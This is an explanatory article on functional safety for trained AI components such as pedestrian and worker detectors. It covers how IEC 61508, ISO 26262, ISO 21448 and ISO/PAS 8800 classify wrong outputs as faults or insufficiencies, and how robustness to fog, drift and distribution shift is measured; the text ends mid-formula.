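# Functional safety of AI components: failures from insufficient performance and robustness, and their consequences

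## Functional safety and how AI components enter safety functions

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering concerned with machines that stay safe only while some function works, such as an emergency stop that cuts the power or a sensor that halts a press. The discipline developed to deal with hardware that wears out and software that contains mistakes. Trained models, which now detect pedestrians for cars and workers for industrial machines, can also fail in another way. A model can run exactly as built, on hardware with no faults, and still miss a person because it performs poorly on that image or because a slight disturbance in the image changes its output. Engineers who give a model a safety task need to know how often this happens and what would prevent the error from causing an injury.

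The reference standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, published in seven parts by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Most of the vocabulary comes from its fourth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

### Harm, risk and the safe state

A driverless forklift carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A trained model marks the people in each image from a forward-facing camera on the forklift. When one of them stands in the forklift's path, a controller cuts the drive motor and applies the brakes.

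The forklift is the *equipment under control*, which can be any machinery, apparatus or plant. The control system that steers it is considered separate. *Harm* means physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case the moving mass of the forklift and its load. A *hazardous event* is an event that may result in harm, such as the forklift driving on towards a worker who has just stepped out from between two racks. IEC notes that whether the event causes injury depends on whether anyone is exposed and whether they can still get out of the way.

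*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and *tolerable risk* is the amount that people accept in a given context. IEC bases that acceptance on the current values of society, while ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions by IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bases it on the current state of the art. India adopted that report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A risk can be tolerable by one measure and not the other. For example, a warehouse operator might show that no detector on the market does better than theirs and still be running a risk that workers and regulators refuse to accept.

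A *safe state* is a condition of the equipment in which the risk is tolerable. The forklift is usually in a safe state when it is standing still, though on a ramp it also needs a brake that holds. IEC also allows for safe states that exist only while something keeps controlling the equipment, as with an aircraft in flight. A *safety function* is meant to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and a sensor triggers a protective stop. The forklift's "stop when a person is in the path" is a protective stop, and the model is one part of it.

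### Where functional safety sits among the ways to reduce risk

Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference, which TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508. They first try to make the design itself safe, for instance by routing forklifts and pedestrians through different aisles or by lowering the top speed. They then add guards and protective devices, such as fences and the person detector. Last, they give users information, such as warning signs and training. Separate aisles rank above signs because they protect people even when every sensor fails, while signs protect only people who read and follow them. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 offers no method for AI in the other two.

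A made-up calculation shows how the steps combine to reduce risk. Suppose that a worker gets in the forklift's way 50 times a year and fails to step aside in one case out of 50. Without protection, that makes one collision a year. If the tolerable rate is one collision in 1,000 years, the measures together must cut the rate by a factor of 1,000. If separate aisles prevent nine encounters out of ten, the detector and brakes have to prevent 99 of every 100 collisions that would still occur. Functional safety is about justifying the belief that they will. The standards express the required dependability of a safety function as a grade called its integrity level.

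### Random and systematic failures

In Egawa and Mariani's wording, a unit fails when it can no longer provide a required function or operates in any way other than as required. Functional safety has long classified failures by their origin.

A *random hardware failure* is a physical breakdown, such as a relay contact welding shut or a memory cell losing its value, that happens at an unpredictable time but at a measurable rate. If 10,000 relays of one type run for 1,000 hours each and one of them welds shut, the rate is about one failure per ten million hours, which an engineer can use in calculations. The engineer can also add a second relay in series, so that the motor loses power even if the first one sticks.

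A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation. If a programmer computes the forklift's braking distance for an empty fork, every loaded forklift of that model will stop too late, every time. Replacing the computer with an identical one, or adding a second computer that runs the same program, will not fix the error.

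Before programmable systems, safety functions existed only in hardware, and according to TR 5469 the discipline concentrated on making random hardware failures rarer and less harmful. With software, the emphasis shifted to systematic failures. Programs do not wear out, so their faults are present from the time the requirements or code are written.

That shift left the discipline without a general way to calculate failure rates, because, as IEC concedes, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. IEC 61508 instead lists requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, based on industrial experience and judgement, and allows a developer who meets all of them to claim the target failure rate. The claim for software therefore rests on a convention about good practice, whereas the claim for a relay can rest on a count of broken parts. Considerable experience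 supports the convention, but that experience concerns programs that people wrote to a specification.

### How a supervised model gets its behaviour

Nobody writes a person detector that way. The usual method is supervised learning, which starts from examples to which people have already attached the right answer. For the forklift, developers collect many thousands of warehouse images, and annotators draw a box around every person; the boxes are the *labels*. The model is a formula *f* with a large number of adjustable values, its *parameters* θ, and it turns an image *x* into predicted boxes. A *loss function* L puts a number on the gap between the predicted boxes and the labels *y*. The training program runs images through the formula, computes the loss, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over. It is looking for the parameters with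 the lowest average loss across the *n* training images:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

In practice it settles for parameters that do well on this measure.

Developers keep two batches of labelled images out of the training data. They use the validation set to decide when to stop training and the test set to evaluate the finished model. The score on the test set estimates the *generalisation error*, which is the model's expected error on new images from its operating environment. The less the test images resemble images from the actual warehouse, the less reliable this estimate is.

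The word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning practitioners and functional safety engineers use it differently. In machine learning, it means checking that training has converged, while in functional safety it means confirming that the finished safety function does what it has to do in its intended use. According to TR 5469, convergence does not guarantee the quality of the final product.

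### Training data in place of a specification

An engineer can specify that the braking controller must cut the drive when a person is within five metres ahead, and a reviewer can trace that requirement to particular lines of code and particular tests. No one can write a comparable requirement that defines a person in terms of pixels. Instead, the choice of training images and the loss function take the place of a formal specification, and TR 5469 treats this substitution as a basic obstacle to verification.

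Gaps in the training data lead to gaps in the component's behaviour. TR 5469 states that "what is not in the data cannot be learned," and even what is in the data may be learned imperfectly. For example, if the training data for a forklift's person detector contains ten thousand upright walkers and a dozen people kneeling to pick up a dropped box, training fits the parameters mainly to the walkers, because they dominate the average loss. TR 5469 warns of this drift towards common cases at the expense of rare but critical ones. Wrong labels also do damage. If annotators skipped people half hidden by a rack, they have in effect specified that the forklift may ignore such people.

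Traceability is also harder to achieve. The developers may well have a document that requires the detector to find kneeling workers, but they cannot point to the parameters that carry out the requirement. They also cannot add this ability in isolation. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to keep the measures against different risks from interfering so that they can check each one separately. Training the detector on new images of kneeling workers changes the same parameters it uses to detect everyone else, so it may get worse at detecting people carrying ladders. Engineers disagree about whether a miss of this kind is a systematic failure, like the miscalculated braking distance, or needs its own category.

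### Model, component, system

The model on the forklift is part of an *AI component*, which also includes the code that prepares the input, the code that interprets the output, and the computer that runs everything. The preparation code might shrink each camera image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, which reduces a distant worker's width from 30 pixels to 10. The interpreting code discards predicted boxes whose confidence score falls below a threshold, so a threshold that is too high discards boxes around real people. Both pieces of code are conventional software and can contain ordinary software mistakes.

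TR 5469 divides the component into layers for this reason. Existing functional safety standards can largely handle the lower layers, which include the hardware, the machine code and the calculation libraries. The hardware can fail at random, and a memory fault can corrupt a correct model's result. Like a software library or a compiler, the model's structure contains little about the task before training sets the parameters. The parameters hold the knowledge of the task, and how hard they are to assess depends on where they came from. When engineers set them by hand, as they can for a simple linear formula, ordinary review works. Engineers can sometimes analyse and verify learned parameters after training, but the parameters of a neural network, the kind of model that most image detectors use, are usually too complex for that.

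The *system* includes the camera, the component, the brake controller, the brakes and the forklift itself, and the safety function depends on all of them. A forklift moving at two metres per second travels one metre during a half-second processing delay, and mud on the lens can make even an excellent model fail. The model's accuracy is therefore evidence about only one part of the system, and the collision rate in the warehouse depends on every part.

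### Three places where AI meets functional safety

TR 5469 covers three arrangements. In the first, AI helps carry out the safety function, as the person detector does. If the detector misses someone, the protective stop does not happen.

Alternatively, AI controls the equipment and a safety function without AI guards it. For example, a learned planner might steer the forklift while a laser scanner with a fixed rule cuts the drive whenever anything comes within a set distance. Safety then depends mainly on the scanner, provided that the planner cannot interfere with it. The planner still has a small effect, because if it keeps steering towards people, the scanner has to act more often, and each demand on the scanner is another chance for it to fail.

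Developers can also use AI as a tool to develop a safety function, without putting the AI on the machine. IEC 61508 already classifies ordinary software tools by the damage that an error in them could do. A text editor without code generation contributes nothing to the running program. An error in a test generator can leave a defect undiscovered, and an error in a compiler can introduce one. By the same logic, an AI assistant that only proposes test cases for the brake controller belongs with the test generators, and one that writes the controller's code belongs with the compilers. The forthcoming third edition of the standard's software part, IEC (2026), adds requirements for such off-line tools.

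A model can become part of a safety function without any change to its parameters. With the laser scanner in place, the camera detector might only slow the forklift early for the comfort of people nearby. If the operator removes the scanner and relies on the camera, the detector becomes part of the safety function. Accordingly, the guidance in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies depending on whether engineers have allocated safety requirements to the AI.

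### What the main standards cover

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry, and is the basis for sector standards. The forklift would come under IEC 61508 or a machinery standard such as IEC 62061. Until recently, the mature standards did not cover AI, and TR 5469 notes that some forbid it. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the scope of its first part, IEC (2026), now includes a clarification on AI. The draft scope from the British standards body BSI refers developers of many learned components to ISO/IEC TS 22440 for additional requirements, but that document is still in preparation.

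ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses hazards from *malfunctioning behaviour*, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent because of a fault in the system. The first edition (ISO, 2011) expressly excluded nominal performance, which is how well a system performs when it has no faults.

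ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO 26262 leaves out. This includes hazards caused by the limits of what a system can do. The standard applies where safety depends on sensors and algorithms perceiving the surroundings correctly, as in emergency braking and automated driving. A typical problem is a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun, even though all its parts work.

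ISO/PAS 8800 extends both of these to AI in vehicles. According to ISO, it addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It is broader in one respect than ISO 21448, because it also covers AI unrelated to perceiving the road, such as a model that tunes an engine controller. It concentrates on how a manufacturer should argue that a particular AI element is safe enough, and sets no detailed product requirements, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, the first part of a planned series of full international standards under the number 8800.

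## When a wrong output counts as a failure

A detector that misses a person has given a wrong output, but engineers disagree about whether it has failed because they define failure differently. In the car industry, the definition determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. If a car's emergency braking relies on a camera and a trained person detector, and the car drives towards a pedestrian without braking, its maker has to decide which kind of hazard occurred.

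### Fault, error and failure

The vocabulary part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), defines three linked terms. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause part or all of the system to fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a value the system computes, observes or measures and the true, specified or theoretically correct value. A *failure* is the permanent or temporary end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

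If a programmer forgets to include a trailer's weight in the formula for a car's stopping distance, the missing term is the fault. When the car tows a trailer, the formula gives 30 metres instead of the true 40, and that discrepancy is the error. The brakes then come on too late, which is the failure and what ISO 26262 calls malfunctioning behaviour.

ISO's 2011 definition of failure was broader than its 2018 one. It covered any loss of the ability to perform a function as required, and a note listed incorrect specification as a source of failure. The 2018 edition dropped the note and required that a failure result from a fault. The 2011 edition also noted that unforeseen operating conditions, as well as faults, could cause errors, so a system without a fault could still have an error.

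Other vocabularies order the terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, uses a general software vocabulary in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that mistake appears in the software. Its definition of failure includes an inability to perform within specified limits. By this definition, a detector that falls short of its specified accuracy has failed, even if no one can find a defect in it.

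### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by *functional insufficiencies*. These insufficiencies can lie in the specification or in the performance of the system.

An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. For example, a car cannot process an uncommon road sign properly if its developers never specified how to treat it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way, such as the short range of a sensor or a lack of computing power.

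A *triggering condition* is a specific circumstance of a driving scenario that exposes a performance insufficiency and sets off the system's reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the perception software's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mix-up. The braking required both, so either better software or a road without such signs would have prevented it. Triggering conditions can also build up gradually, as when dusk falls while the windscreen gets dirtier.

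A limit counts as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. For example, a detector's inability to tell a tall pedestrian from a short one probably endangers nobody. Analysts call a limit a *potential* insufficiency until they have established its link to a hazard. An insufficiency can also be unknown until a triggering condition exposes it, which may happen after the car has gone on sale.

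The definitions also cover use that the system's maker did not intend. If a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign, the misuse is a triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while a highway assistant steers does not cause the car to steer wrongly, but cannot correct it if it does. ISO therefore also treats a system's inability to detect the sleeping driver as a functional insufficiency. In ISO's example, one triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path and another makes the driver-monitoring camera miss the driver's inattention. Harm occurs only if both conditions coincide with an inattentive driver.

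### How the chain changes for a trained network

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes stands in front of a dark hedge. The car's detection network computes a confidence of 0.3 for a box around the pedestrian, but the code that processes the network's output discards every box below 0.5, so the detector reports an empty road. The braking controller handles this report correctly, and the car drives on.

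The report of an empty road is an error under the ISO 26262 definition because it differs from the truth, but no fault caused it. The memory holds the weights that training produced, the processor multiplied them correctly, and the code applied the threshold that the developers chose. The error came from a limit inside the network combined with a circumstance outside it, whereas the conventional chain begins with a fault.

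When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, ISO calls the result an *output insufficiency* of that element. It may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle by itself, as in a car that has only a camera. In a car that brakes if either the camera or a radar detects an obstacle, a camera that misses a pedestrian leads to hazardous behaviour only if the radar misses the pedestrian too. ISO therefore distinguishes single-point from multiple-point insufficiencies, as ISO 26262 does for faults.

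According to a note in ISO's 2018 vocabulary, a subsystem in an error state could result in a fault for the system it belongs to. An engineer who looks only at the detector finds no fault in it, but one who looks at the whole car could count the detector's wrong report as the fault and the missing braking as the failure.

ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in vehicles, keeps both chains, and ISO counts the trained model among the AI elements whose errors the document covers. The draft scope in *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) referred to functional insufficiencies, "classic systematic faults" and random hardware faults. The published text replaced "fault" with "error", and the scope of the planned ISO 8800 series refers simply to "AI errors". Because "error" names the symptom rather than the cause, developers can record a wrong output before they know what caused it.

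Developers have to find out where a failure comes from, because its origin determines which standard applies. An adapted version of ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system, and an extended version of ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. For the insufficiencies, ISO adds a causal model that developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of a kind of animal missing from the training data because nobody specified that it should be included. When such an animal stands on the road, the model overlooks it or mistakes it for something else. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, and the root cause is the incomplete data specification.

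### Four hard cases

The following cases apply the definitions to a car. They lie near the borders between these categories, and a small change in the facts would put most of them in a different one.

| Case | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in a stored weight | Random hardware fault | Outside the scope | Random hardware error |
| An annotator mislabels a training image | Systematic fault if the label breaks the labelling rules | Possible cause of a performance insufficiency | Systematic error or root cause of an output insufficiency |
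| No requirement mentions wheelchair users | No fault, since the system meets its specification | Insufficiency of specification | Output insufficiency |
| Low sun blinds the camera | No fault if the camera meets its specification | Performance insufficiency; low sun is the triggering condition | Output insufficiency if the network misreads the washed-out image |

Radiation or electrical noise can change the value stored in a memory cell without damaging the cell. ISO 26262 counts these *soft errors* among transient faults, but their effects vary widely. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The detector may therefore work as before or produce nonsense. Engineers can find the flipped bit by comparing the memory with a reference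 copy of the weights, and can restore the detector by reloading that copy, but they have no such reference for the answers a network should give on images it has never seen.

If the labelling rules required annotators to box every visible person in an image and one of them skipped a half-hidden cyclist, the missing label looks like a development fault, comparable to a typing mistake in the code. If the instructions were to skip half-hidden people, the annotator did nothing wrong and the insufficiency lies in the specification.

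The cause of a failure is harder to establish in an AI component than in ordinary software. Developers may correct one wrong label among 100,000, retrain the detector, and find that it still misses the same cyclist, because thousands of other images shaped the same weights. In that case, the wrong label was a defect in the data but did not cause the failure. A labelling error repeated throughout the data set is a much more likely cause.

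**The unmentioned wheelchair user.** This case closely resembles the uncommon road sign in ISO 21448. A detector that misses wheelchair users may satisfy every line of a specification that mentions only people on foot, but that specification is incomplete. Even if the requirement said "people", which includes wheelchair users, the specification can still be incomplete, because ISO includes derived requirements in the term. If the requirements for the training data listed only pedestrians and cyclists, the gap is still in the specification. The case would be a performance insufficiency only if those requirements and the images both included wheelchair users and the detector still missed them.

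An engineer could have called the same miss a failure under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, because of its note on incorrect specifications. That reading also fits the older practice of IEC 61508, which treats a mistake in the requirements as a systematic fault.

Bright enough light turns part of any image sensor's picture white, and a sensor that reaches its limit in this way is working normally. A scratched lens that scatters the light across the picture is a fault, as is a camera that tolerates less glare than its data sheet specifies.

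If the network marks the part of the road hidden by the white patch as not visible, its output is correct and the car can slow down. If it marks that part as empty road, it has an output insufficiency in addition to the camera's, which makes this a question of the network's robustness.

### The argument for a separate category

ISO 21448 rests on the idea that a wrong output from a fault-free network is not a fault and needs a framework of its own. The argument runs as follows:

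1. A fault is an abnormal condition, and under ISO 26262 there is no failure without a fault.
2. If developers trained a network as planned, and its code and hardware are sound, nothing in the network is abnormal.
3. Such a network still gives wrong outputs on some inputs. Its developers expect this, since even a good score on the test set leaves some errors.
4. Some wrong outputs are therefore neither faults nor the result of faults.
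5. The measures in ISO 26262 presuppose that the intended functionality is safe, and they target faults that make the system deviate from it.
6. Wrong outputs of this kind therefore need other measures, and developers find those in ISO 21448.

Most of the dispute concerns the claim that nothing in the network is abnormal. ISO supports this claim by defining intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. If detectors of this type are known to miss some pedestrians in front of dark hedges, then missing them counts as intended behaviour in this technical sense.

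The reply starts from the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause that only a change such as a redesign can remove. ISO 26262 has much the same wording, which Khlaaf cites when arguing that software failures are systematic. The missed pedestrian appears to fit every part of this definition. With the weights fixed, the network will in principle give the same wrong answer each time it receives the same image, and an identical spare computer will give that answer too. To remove the error, developers have to change the data, the training or the network, which are all design changes. The wider IEC definition of failure includes operating in any way other than as required, so it does not require an abnormal condition.

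This reply largely succeeds on whether to call the missed pedestrian a systematic failure. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and defends having a separate standard because the measures against them are different. The claim that the missed pedestrian cannot be a systematic failure relies on a restriction in the automotive definition that the IEC definition does not contain.

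The reply has two weak points. One is the phrase "as required". If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 40 metres, each miss breaks it. But no supplier of a trained detector could honestly promise that, so the requirement is more likely to be a rate, say 99.9% of pedestrians. A fleet that encounters 100,000 pedestrians a day could then miss 100 of them and still meet the requirement. Each miss would be a wrong output, but no single miss would be a failure to perform as required. Any failure would lie with whoever chose 99.9%.

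The other is the idea that a design change removes the cause. Once the programmer has put the trailer's weight into the formula, the late braking does not happen again. Retraining the detector on people in front of hedges can also change how it detects everyone else, so developers replace one set of errors with another that they hope is smaller. In some images the pedestrian covers so few pixels that no network could find them, and then only a better camera or a lower speed would help. These are also design changes, so the IEC definition still holds for the car as a whole, but they do not correct a mistake in the model.

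Even if the reply is right about the label, such errors still need other measures. Traditional software practices require reviewing the code that runs a network, but that review cannot show whether the network will miss the pedestrian in front of the hedge. A maker that classed the miss as systematic and applied only those practices would have no support for claiming a low failure rate. Khlaaf, who accepts that software failures are systematic, makes a similar point about hardware techniques. Measuring software through random failures, Khlaaf argues, does not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones, and the difficulty is worse for machine learning.

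### What turns on the choice in practice

The classification determines what the maker does next. A second computer is a good remedy for a hardware fault, because the same bit is unlikely to flip in both. It does not help against low sun if it uses the same network and the same camera. ISO names other responses to insufficiencies, including improving the system, restricting the function and handing control to the driver. For the blinded camera, that could mean a sensor that copes better with glare, or a lower top speed when the sun is low in front of the car.

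How a wrong output is classified also determines what evidence the maker needs. Under ISO 26262, the maker has to show that the process followed the requirements for the relevant integrity level and that hardware faults are rare enough. The standard's vocabulary defines a failure rate only for hardware, so it does not cover how often a network without faults errs, and assigning a rate to those errors is a separate problem. Under ISO 21448, the maker needs an *acceptance criterion*, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The maker also needs a *validation target*, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, to show whether the car meets that criterion.

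Much of this work consists of looking for hazardous situations rather than defects. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The search continues after the car is sold, since ISO expects manufacturers to monitor incidents in the field. In conventional functional safety, a car that follows its specification needs less justification, because ISO 26262 assumes that the specified function is safe.

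When the subject is split between standards, neither of two teams may deal with the mislabelled image, because one regards it as a limit of the model and the other as a mistake in the process. ISO allows requirements to draw on both standards, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of cause in one document, which should make such gaps rarer. The boundaries may still change, as ISO has marked ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

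Outside road traffic, manufacturers have fewer options, because IEC 61508 has categories only for random and systematic failures, not for limited performance. The maker of the warehouse forklift can treat a missed worker as a systematic failure and look for measures that the traditional list does not contain, or it can voluntarily use the method of ISO 21448. If it does neither and classifies the miss as "not a failure", no safety process will cover the miss.

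### The split in the Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) also divides the problem, but by where the remedy belongs, whatever the cause. This assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany is a translation of a 2021 text. It covers AI applications of all kinds, from credit decisions to autonomous vehicles, and groups their risks into six dimensions, of which reliability and "safety and security" matter here.

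Reliability concerns the AI component itself. The assessor first asks for a description of the *application domain*, which is the input the application should process correctly. One risk area is wrong predictions on ordinary input from this domain, and another is robustness to noise or deliberate manipulation. A third covers input from outside the domain, which the component should recognise and intercept. Others cover uncertainty estimates and changes over time. The missed pedestrian in front of the hedge is a reliability problem, as is a network misreading a picture washed out by the sun.

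Functional safety is a risk area within safety and security. Poretschkin and colleagues define it as the risk of accidental injury or property damage caused or facilitated by a malfunction or failure of the application due to a flawed *embedding*. The embedding is the conventional software around the AI component, which passes it data, checks its outputs and reacts to them. In one of their examples, a device that navigates by camera does not recognise glass as an obstacle. Improving its recognition of glass falls under reliability, while adding a pressure sensor that stops the device when it meets resistance falls under functional safety.

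The division makes the team that trains the model responsible for working on its errors, and the team that builds the surrounding system responsible for limiting the damage from those that remain. The catalogue also counts incorrect predictions as "malfunctions" even when nothing in the component is broken, which avoids the dispute over whether a wrong output is a fault. In ISO 26262 the word has nearly the opposite meaning, so a car maker that uses both documents has to keep the two senses separate.

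Reading the functional safety part on its own would be a mistake, however. In IEC 61508 the safety function runs from the sensor to the brakes, so a poor detector is a weakness of the function itself. The catalogue treats a poor detector primarily as a reliability problem, so an application could have a sound embedding and still hit people whom neither the detector nor any other sensor noticed. To prevent this, the catalogue links the two parts. The reliability part already requires the highest level of protection where a wrong prediction can injure someone, as in pedestrian detection, and the risks identified there feed into the safety analysis.

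If a car correctly detects a person who runs into the road but cannot stop in time, Poretschkin and colleagues leave the collision out of functional safety, because the AI performed its task correctly. Under ISO 21448, however, the same collision could point to an insufficiency, either in the brakes or in a specification that let the car drive too fast to stop in time.

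## Insufficient robustness

A person detector that finds 95 of every 100 pedestrians in its test set may miss many of them when fog lowers the contrast or a pedestrian wears a different coat. The test score does not reflect this weakness if every test image shows a clear day. Engineers therefore assess robustness separately from average performance. *Robustness* is the ability to perform acceptably when inputs are noisy, disturbed or unusual.

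*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021) has a stricter definition, under which a robust system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances. No camera-based detector could meet this definition, because a camera records nothing in complete darkness. A usable requirement specifies the circumstances and the acceptable loss of performance, for example that the detector must find at least 90% of pedestrians within 40 metres when fog limits visibility to 150 metres.

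*Resilience* differs from robustness. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, call a system resilient if it degrades gracefully. For example, if fog halves the distance at which a detector finds pedestrians and the car slows down to match, the car is resilient even though its detector is not robust.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft third part of the same series, distinguishes *in-domain* robustness from robustness to inputs outside the intended domain. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a poor microphone are disturbances within the recogniser's domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Users may still want to know how well the recogniser handles Austrian German, although it was not designed for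 that.

### Kinds of robustness failure

*Natural corruption* is damage to the input on its way from the scene to the model, such as fog, rain, motion blur or sensor noise. The scene stays the same, so engineers can compare the model's output on a clean image with its output on a corrupted copy.

In a *distribution shift*, the inputs in operation differ as a group from those in training, even if no single image is corrupted. Suppose a detector finds 98% of adults and 80% of children. It then finds 96.2% of the people in a test set with 90% adults, but only 85.4% outside a school where 70% of the people are children.

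Weather and nightfall can shift the distribution much further. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das et al., 2026) tested five detectors, trained on 12,424 images of clear days, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. It measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects and when more of its reports are correct. For detecting people, the score fell by 9 to 13% in fog, 21 to 27% in rain and 35 to 49% at night. The paper attributes these losses solely to the conditions, but differences between the image collections may also have contributed, because the training images and the bad-weather images came from different collections and the second supplied no clear-day images for comparison.

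*Rare objects*, like the kneeling workers in the forklift's training data, are hard to detect even in perfect light, and disturbances make this worse. The clear-day images contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses. At night the score for cars fell by 22 to 34%, and the score for buses by 77 to 88%. Mahin and colleagues attribute the better result for cars to their size and distinctive structure. Buses are even larger, so their scarcity in training seems at least as good an explanation. The exact percentages are unreliable because the night images contained only 57 buses.

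*Drift* is a change in the inputs after a model is deployed. A person detector from 2015 would have encountered few electric scooters, and a warehouse may issue new uniforms or replace its lamps. The model stays the same, but its error rate changes. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which concerns learned components in aircraft, Pai (2025) notes that an error rate stays constant only while the mix of inputs does, so any stated rate should come with the period for which it holds. Under the draft third part, operators must regularly collect fresh data and check it against the original thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper for the certification company TÜV Austria, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) list missing drift controls among the common pitfalls in their audits.

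A detector can also be unstable from frame to frame. Many networks process each image independently, so a small change between two frames can make them miss a pedestrian they had just detected. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector finds a pedestrian in 90 of 100 frames. If the ten misses are scattered, software that stores the pedestrian's last position for a fraction of a second can fill the gaps. If they are consecutive, a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres without detecting the pedestrian, although the score per image is still 90%. Consecutive misses are a realistic concern because, as Pai points out, successive video frames are correlated, and a network that fails on one will often fail on the next.

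People can craft inputs that make a network fail, often with changes too small for a human to notice. According to ISO/IEC, developers can reduce this weakness only to a degree. An attacker can use such inputs to choose when and where the error occurs, so their rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection.

### Error under graded corruptions

The most common way to measure robustness is to corrupt a labelled test set. For example, engineers add fog at several strengths to clean images, run a person detector on each version and record how much its score falls. The labels stay valid because the people in the images have not moved.

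Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, turn such results into a *resilience score*, although it measures robustness in the sense used here. For corruption type *i* at three severity levels *l*, with Acc standing for the detector's score, it is

$$RS_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} \text{Acc}_{i,l}}{3 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A detector that scores 80 on clean data and 70, 60 and 30 under light, medium and dense fog has a resilience score of 160/240, or 67%. Averaging this score over all types of corruption gives one figure for the detector. Another common measure, the mean corruption error, compares the detector with a fixed reference model under the same corruption. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes both measures.

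Ratios of this kind can mislead a buyer, because a detector with a low clear-day score can keep a larger share of it and still perform worse in bad weather. Among the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-day score, 80%, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m started higher and still scored better in bad weather, at 0.51 against 0.45. An engineer who has to limit collisions needs the absolute miss rate in each condition.

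The result also depends on which errors are counted. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that the usual metrics cannot evaluate detectors in a way that suits the application. They use detailed outlines of the objects in each image to sort detection errors into categories by rule, and calculate a miss rate on the filtered errors.

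### Stability and guaranteed radii

A *stability* measure compares a model's outputs with each other instead of with the truth. ISO/IEC define stability as the ability to produce an invariant output under specified disturbances of the input. For a detector, this could mean measuring how far its box around a pedestrian shifts when the image becomes blurred. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) applies the idea to models that link images with text. It gives each road scene a hazard score, using phrases such as "road debris on the street" and "a clear road with no obstacles", and tracks how far the score drifts as fog, blur or darkness increases. Stability measures need no labels, but a stable output can still be wrong, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in every version of an image.

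Both measures rely on samples. A *guaranteed radius* covers every possible change up to a certain size. For an input $x_0$ and a model *f*, it is the largest change ε to the individual input values that cannot alter the output:

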